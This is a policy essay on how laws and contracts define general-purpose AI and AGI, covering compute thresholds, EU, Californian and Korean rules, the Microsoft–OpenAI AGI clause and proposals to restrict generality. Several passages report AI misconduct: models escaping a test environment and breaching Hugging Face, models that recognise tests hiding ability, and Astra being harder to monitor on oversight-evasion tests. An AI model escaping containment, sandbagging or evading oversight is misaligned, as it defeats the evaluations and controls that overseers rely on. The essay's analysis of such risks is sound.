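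DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with models above either threshold had to report their training and safety tests to the federal government. The biological threshold covered specialised models because of what they might help people make, whereas the Commission now uses the same number to help identify general models. Neither California's law nor the EU's Act has a separate compute threshold for biology.

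President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and applies to the companies that signed it, including Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for models. Its coverage of companies therefore doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, but an auditor would need one, or some substitute, to decide which of a company's models are superintelligent.

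### Five ways into scope, and what twenty jurisdictions do

Schwab and colleagues examined how 19 countries and the European Union define general-purpose AI and related classes. They chose places without a frontier developer, so their study leaves out the United States and China. They found five ways in which a definition can bring a system into scope:

- **By description.** The system matches a written account, such as the Act's reference to significant generality.
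- **By capability.** The system crosses a numerical threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **By context of use.** The rule depends on where or how somebody uses the system.
- **By designation.** A public authority names the system.
- **By type of output.** The system produces a certain kind of content, such as text or images.

One law can use several of these criteria. A compute threshold classifies models by capability only indirectly, because compute is an input and capability has to be inferred from it.

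Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and fifteen of those rely only on description, type of output or both. Singapore is one of the fifteen. Its 2024 framework for generative AI, which is guidance and not law, covers models that produce text, images or other media. A definition like that could include a specialised music generator but exclude a broad model that controls robots.

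Only the EU and South Korea also use numerical thresholds and designation, and South Korea adds the context of use. South Korea's Framework Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree places extra safety duties on systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meet further criteria. Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output.

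Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions, and just over two-thirds do not include the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen include none of the six features that the researchers associate with general-purpose AI, because they define generative AI only by what it produces. Korea's four definitions refer to scale, training data, advanced capability and impact, but not to a variety of tasks. A protein model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore be subject to safety duties in Korea but not in California, where a model must also be designed for generality to be covered.

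The study also found that only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, while nearly half of the non-binding documents define it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in the documents with the least legal effect. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop.

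Most prohibitions follow the older, use-based design: of 127, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 takes effect at a specified level of capability. Banning uses rather than capabilities makes enforcement slower, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but has to wait for somebody to misuse a system.

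These counts are better evidence of how governments write rules than of how strict the rules are. The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a long, weak guideline can count for more than a short, strict law. They also acknowledge that they built their list of features partly from the EU's Act and then found that the EU was the only jurisdiction to cover all six. The scarcity of binding duties on developers is a more reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on that list.

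### What is in force in December 2026

| Rules | What brings a system into scope | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | A prohibited practice; for intimate images, also foreseeable output without safeguards | In force since February 2025, with the newest since 2 December 2026 |
| EU transparency rules | Talking to people or generating content | In force since August 2026; older generators have had to mark their output since 2 December |
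| EU duties for general-purpose models | Generality, with extra duties for systemic risk | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Intended purpose | Postponed to December 2027 for the Annex III list and August 2028 for regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | A foundation model above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer's frontier model | Not until 1 January 2027 |
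| South Korea's Framework Act | Area of use, generative output, or 10²⁶ FLOP with further criteria | In force since January 2026 |
| Singapore's generative AI framework | Type of output | Guidance only |
| White House accord | The company signed it | Voluntary |

The EU's newer design is therefore taking effect before the older one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay in the high-risk rules mainly to missing technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. A high-risk system on sale before its date is generally exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, so a company that launches a hiring tool in 2026 may not have to comply for years.

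The Commission can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on such models. There are no technical standards for these models either. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a formal standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one.

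### Five systems under three laws

Suppose a company wants to offer five systems in the EU, California and South Korea:

- a classifier that ranks job applicants, trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP
- a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as Evo 2
- a small text-to-image generator trained with 10²² FLOP
- a chat model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- an assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which the company made by fine-tuning that chat model with another 10²⁰ FLOP

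No regulator has ruled on these examples, so the table gives the most natural reading of each law.

| System | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's Framework Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Not covered | High-impact |
| Protein model | Not a general-purpose model | Not covered | Not covered, unless it becomes part of a high-impact use |
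| Image generator | Probably not a general-purpose model, but the intimate-image ban and marking rules apply | Not covered | Generative AI, with notice and labelling |
| Chat model | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Generative AI, below the threshold for safety duties |
| Triage assistant | High-risk system on a general-purpose model | Not covered | High-impact, and generative if it writes its answers |

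The three laws differ most clearly on the chat model. In the EU, its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In California, the developer has no duties under SB 53 unless it has another model above the threshold, which is more than three times the compute used for this one. Korea would require labels, but not the extra safety measures. All three laws are consistent with the model being general, but they differ on how much compute makes a general model risky enough to need special rules.

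Korea's duties for the hiring classifier began almost two years before the EU's are due to begin. SB 53 never applies to the classifier, however many people it wrongly rejects, because the law is about catastrophes. Anti-discrimination law still protects applicants in California when an employer uses software.

The protein model falls outside all three laws unless someone uses it in a regulated product. It has ten times the compute in the Commission's test for generality, but it doesn't generate language. Protein sequences probably wouldn't count as language, even though they are written in letters and the Commission counts computer code as text, because they don't let a model communicate or reason about other subjects. Under the revoked American order, the model would have had ten times the compute in the biological threshold.

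The image generator used a hundredth of the protein model's compute, but its provider has more duties in the EU and Korea because of what the generator produces. The intimate-image ban applies regardless of the model's size.

Both of the EU's designs apply to the triage assistant. The original developer remains responsible for the chat model. The company that fine-tuned it used only one part in 300,000 of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become the provider of a new model. But it does become the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. If the assistant is also a medical device, the later date for regulated products may also apply. In California, if the original model had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, its developer would have duties under SB 53, but the company that fine-tuned it still would not, because it didn't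 use that much compute itself.

### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute is useful because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which the developer can estimate fairly easily before training begins. A company can then find out which rules apply before it pays for training.

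Compute is a very weak measure of generality across all kinds of AI. Evo 2 used about as much compute as the K2 Team's largest language model, but it works only with DNA. The Commission's own examples also show this weakness, since it has to use the type of output to exclude the chess and weather models, and human judgment to exclude the speech transcriber.

Compute is more useful for comparing language models. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will usually be competent at more tasks than one trained with 10²². But training compute still leaves out a lot. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same amount, and a good harness can make a model more capable without further training. As methods improve, developers also need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered.

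Compute thresholds in California and EU law serve different purposes at different levels. SB 53 addresses breadth with the words "designed for generality of output" and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold has a similar role. Only the Commission's 10²³ threshold is meant to indicate generality, and it needs the most exceptions.

Outsiders often can't check the number either. Few companies publish as much about their training as the K2 Team does, so everyone else has to rely on estimates. From January 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it and whether developers can tell before they start training. These two aims conflict. Outsiders could measure breadth more directly with benchmarks,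 which the Commission says it may take into account in future, but developers can't run benchmarks on a model they haven't trained yet.

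## Whether policy should rest on generality, on the label AGI, or on neither

Legislators have written rules for general-purpose models without defining AGI. People who worry about the same dangers disagree about whether those models need separate rules. Some would regulate how people use AI, or the companies that build it, while others would ban building the most general systems.

### The case for duties on developers

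The argument for treating general-purpose models separately runs roughly as follows:

1. One model serves many products and many uses.
2. Training fixes most of what the model can do before anyone knows what those uses will be.
3. Companies that build products on the model can't inspect its training, and each of them tests it for only one job.
4. Some dangers come from the model itself and can appear in any product that contains it.
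5. The developer should therefore have some duties that don't depend on the use.

Schwab and colleagues rely on similar premises and use the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce such images, but people may then produce them wherever the model is available. A company that adds the model to a greeting-card app had no part in those choices.

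Having the developer test a model can also cost less than having every company that builds on it do so. Suppose 1,000 companies build on one model, and a serious test of whether it helps with cyberattacks costs $200,000. If every company ran the test, they would spend $200 million in total, mostly repeating one another's work. The developer could instead spend $5 million on a much better test and share the results with all of them.

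The premise about training is the weakest, because fine-tuning or software built around the model can add abilities later. A hospital that connects a model to its prescribing system also creates a danger that the developer's tests would probably miss. The premise about inspection is weaker for open models, which anyone can download and examine, though few small companies have the expertise to examine them well. The argument therefore supports dividing duties between the developer and the company that makes the product.

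Part of the argument applies to narrow systems too. Hospitals couldn't inspect the training of Epic's sepsis model either, but Epic knew that hospitals would use it to predict sepsis, so a regulator could have held the company to that purpose. Generality matters because it removes the stated purpose that manufacturers normally use to decide what to test. None of the premises refers to AGI, and all could be true of a model that nobody would call AGI.

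### Regulating only the use

Supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment. The same model can write birthday poems or reject job applicants, and they argue that only the second use needs to be regulated.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that users can rarely detect, let alone fix, a dangerous property that a model acquired in training. It makes little sense to put the duty on users if the worry is that a model might blackmail or defraud them.

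They also dispute that use-based rules are less burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and all business users except small ones, if the AI made decisions affecting people's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. It defined these decisions so broadly that, on their reading, a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. This example is stronger evidence against a badly drafted definition than against use-based rules in general, since a law could cover only the choice of whom to interview or hire. Use-based rules also apply to narrow hiring software, which a law about general-purpose models would not cover.

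For many countries, the choice depends on what they can enforce. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can't realistically constrain one and should govern deployment instead. Leicht cites repeated delays in the EU's AI Act and a US government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic matter.

A related dispute is whether European rules improve products elsewhere. A company can sell one trained model everywhere and supply fuller documents only in Europe, at little extra cost. If a rule requires changes to the model itself, making one version for every market may be cheaper. Developers' duties are therefore more likely to protect people abroad if those duties affect how a model is trained, but a small country's market may be too small for it to impose them alone.

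### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply special rules to large AI developers. Their sample statute covers a company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on general AI research, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. They also leave the duties open. These could range from publishing information to appointing a chief risk officer or accepting inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

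Their main reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would meet a threshold for regulation. It might also have a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

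A company-based rule also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which is useful because OpenAI and its competitors update their products constantly. The developer could report regularly on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in anything it trains or runs, with extra reports in between for any major decision.

The duties could instead start when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, and that a company facing extra duties whenever it finds one has a reason not to look. A regulator could avoid this incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, whatever the results, but it would first need a way to decide which developers are large.

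Companies might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

Cheap imitation is harder to deal with. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $2 billion to develop and the cost halves every year. After four years it costs $125 million, an eighth of the sample threshold. The rule would cover the first company to develop the ability but could miss most of the later ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

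Their proposal also relies on generality. The sample statute counts only research meant to produce models that perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. This is close to a definition of AGI, although it applies to research with that aim whether or not it succeeds. The wording matters less than it would in a law about models, because few companies spend $1 billion a year on AI research and it is usually clear what kind they are doing.

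Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it and hear companies' appeals, which could then go to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would be stifling. The body would also need its own criteria for who counts as a frontier developer.

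### Whether reaching AGI would be an event

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that a declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and whose use immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear threshold nor an immediate effect.

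Their argument about the economy depends on diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through businesses and everyday life. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to invent products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. A law firm with a model that drafts excellent contracts still has to decide who checks them, how to charge for them and what its insurer will accept. People also move to other work as machines take over some tasks. If software does all the bookkeeping, bookkeeping becomes cheap and makes up a smaller share of valuable work. A definition based on "most economically valuable work", like the one in OpenAI's charter, therefore sets a threshold that changes as automation spreads.

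On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it can change in the world. Power also depends on the access people give the system. A model capable of running an electricity grid has no power over one until somebody connects the two. They conclude that no level of capability automatically ends human control.

They also think people can judge only in retrospect whether a system was AGI in the sense that matters. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but definitions describe a system's properties, and its effects depend heavily on what society does with it.

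The argument about diffusion is strong for jobs and economic growth, though AI may spread faster than electricity did because it needs less new equipment. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days of its launch. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't require wide adoption. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, recalls that during testing earlier in the year, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Capability is not the same as power, but a sufficiently capable agent may be able to use its capability to gain power.

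The same incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the label, because nobody had to decide whether those models were AGI before investigating the breach. And if people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, a law that applies only once AGI is recognised will start too late. That is a good reason not to make AGI the trigger for regulation, but it doesn't settle whether governments should act earlier on other evidence.

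### Whether the term shields companies

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, think the term does harm even before anyone claims to have built AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term a vague signifier that helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting enormous private and public investment. They say companies choose definitions to suit their finances, and that promises of a future machine distract from present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has argued that AI's emissions shouldn't worry people because AGI will solve climate change.

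They also argue that promises of AGI affected policy by helping to motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The US House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Hanna and Bender are convincing about incentives. A company that promises AGI can attract money without committing itself to anything a customer could check. But when they describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, they confuse the training task with the many tasks those systems can do. People who fear AGI also use the term to demand stricter regulation, so it doesn't always protect companies.

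Aguilera Briones makes the criticism more precise, arguing that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company that wrote it profits from it, though this alone doesn't make the definition wrong. Anyone proposing a definition for a law or contract should therefore ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change it.

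### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave the label AGI commercial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI later explained, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

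OpenAI's charter supplied the public definition of AGI, but a contract needs something more concrete, as Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

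Profits are a poor test of generality, even though they are easier to estimate than general intelligence. A very good advertising system might earn $100 billion without being able to do anything else, and a general system might never earn that much if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this prematurely. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by then. OpenAI was therefore the answer to almost all of Aguilera Briones's questions about the public definition. It wrote the definition, stood to gain from it and certified whether the company had met it.

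In October 2025, the companies changed these terms to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access to the technology. But OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted until AGI.

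If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, a decision by the panel one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to apply a contested definition with billions of dollars at stake.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) says that its payments to Microsoft, up to a total cap, will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads it as the end of the clause, and The Decoder reports that the clause is gone.

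| Period | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, reportedly with a $100 billion profit test from 2023 | Microsoft's rights to the resulting system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Revenue payments, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody, under the announced terms | None of the announced terms |

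When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

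The contract is good evidence that AGI is hard to use as a legal trigger. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in clarity tried a board decision, reportedly a profit test, and an expert panel before choosing dates and a cap on payments. Legislators would have a harder job because their definition would bind companies that never agreed to it. However, the companies were also renegotiating many other terms, including where OpenAI could sell its products, so vagueness may not have been the only reason they dropped the clause.

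### Proposals to restrict generality

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop companies from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that a system with all three could replace people throughout the economy and escape human control, but that people keep an important role if any one is missing. For example, AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous.

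Aguirre proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A developer would have to register a system strong in two of them before training it. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need advance approval of its safety plan and would be liable for harm even without negligence. Nobody could train a system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits.

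The proposal is coherent because the three properties can vary separately, but each is a matter of degree, so a regulator would need three thresholds. Autonomy is especially difficult to regulate because people can add it after training. If a company is allowed to sell a general, capable chat model, a customer can write software that lets the model act without supervision. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict the chat model too or monitor what all its users build.

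The older idea of "tool AI" also limits autonomy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in 2012 using the example of Google Maps. The software calculates a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A tool could be very intelligent, and even general, as long as people chose what to do with its answers.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that agents would be more useful than tools and would therefore displace them. An agent that took 200 five-second steps to repair a program would finish in about 17 minutes, but the job would take nearly two hours if a person spent 30 seconds approving each step. OpenAI's marketing fits Branwen's prediction, since Fried reports that the company designed Astra to work directly inside software instead of recommending what a person should do next.

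A company could instead require approval only for steps that could do serious damage. If there were three of these among the 200, approving them would add 90 seconds. This works when somebody can identify the dangerous steps in advance, which is easier when the step is making a payment or deleting a file than when it is writing code that might contain a subtle flaw.

The engineer Eric Drexler offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that society could have general ability without building a general agent. Separate AI services would each do a bounded task, and some would help to develop new services. To find a medicine, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan the trials, while people set the goals and chose between the options. Drexler called the whole collection "comprehensive AI services".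 His proposal was partly a forecast, since he thought AI development already worked this way.

The forecast has been only partly right. Companies sell many products with bounded jobs, but one general-purpose model often lies behind all of them, because adapting it is cheaper than building a new one. People can still organise work as Drexler proposed, but the bounds then come from the product rather than the model, and they could fail.

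A collection of narrow tools isn't necessarily safe either. If the tools call one another automatically and a program sets their goals, the collection may behave like a general agent even though none of the tools is one. A language model that operates a biological design tool is already a small example. A regulator would have to find out who or what sets the goals and what the whole system can act on.

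In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The statement describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is far beyond most definitions of AGI. The prohibition would leave today's general-purpose models legal.

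The statement doesn't say how to enforce the prohibition. A brief public appeal can reasonably leave that to later negotiations, but the prohibition's success depends on how it is enforced. A developer may not know before training whether a system will outperform everyone, and the system can be tested only once it exists. Models that recognise tests could also hide some of their ability.

Limits on compute are easier to check because large training runs need enormous data centres and specialised chips. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. If each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 GPUs would reach Aguirre's training limit in about 116 days, which suggests that the limit would affect leading companies almost immediately. Inspectors could probably find a facility of that size, so the limit seems enforceable for now.

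Verification would become harder as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 3 × 10²⁵ after five years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller data centres. Lower limits would also affect more harmless projects, because inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether a company is training a general agent or a model of DNA. A country that enforced the limit on its own would also give up useful products without stopping development elsewhere, which is why Aguirre wants an international agreement.

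### What a regulator would do when a company announces AGI

The table shows what each position would imply if a company announced that its newest model was AGI. Most of these positions were not written as instructions for that situation, so several entries are inferences.

| Position | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Check that the company has tested the model and reported the results, and require new tests if the claim rests on abilities that the earlier ones missed |
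| Rules on use only | Take no new action until someone uses the model for a regulated purpose, such as hiring |
| Rules on large companies | Apply the duties the company already has, and ask about new abilities, internal uses and security |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ignore the label, and keep tracking how people use AI and what access they give it |
| Hanna and Bender | Ask who benefits from the claim, and hold the company responsible for present harms |
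| Aguirre | Assess the model's autonomy, generality and intelligence, require approval if all three are high, and stop the project if it exceeds the compute limits |
| Tool AI and Drexler's services | Require people to keep control of important decisions, or require the company to divide the work into bounded services |
| The superintelligence statement | Find out whether the system is approaching superintelligence, and stop development if it is |
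| A law triggered by AGI | Ask a panel to decide whether the model meets the legal definition, and apply the special duties only if it does |

Only a law that depended on the term AGI would make the regulator decide whether a company had used it correctly. Such a law would also affect how companies describe their models. If the term brought costly duties, a developer would avoid it and call the same model an advanced assistant. The developer would have a reason to use the term early if that released it from payments, as the Microsoft contract once could.

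The launch of Astra also gave regulators information that was more useful than the claim about AGI. Brockman presented that claim as his personal view and left users to decide, so there was little to verify. But Fried reports that OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company limited Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A regulator could ask to see those test results, check who has access and require better monitoring before the next release.
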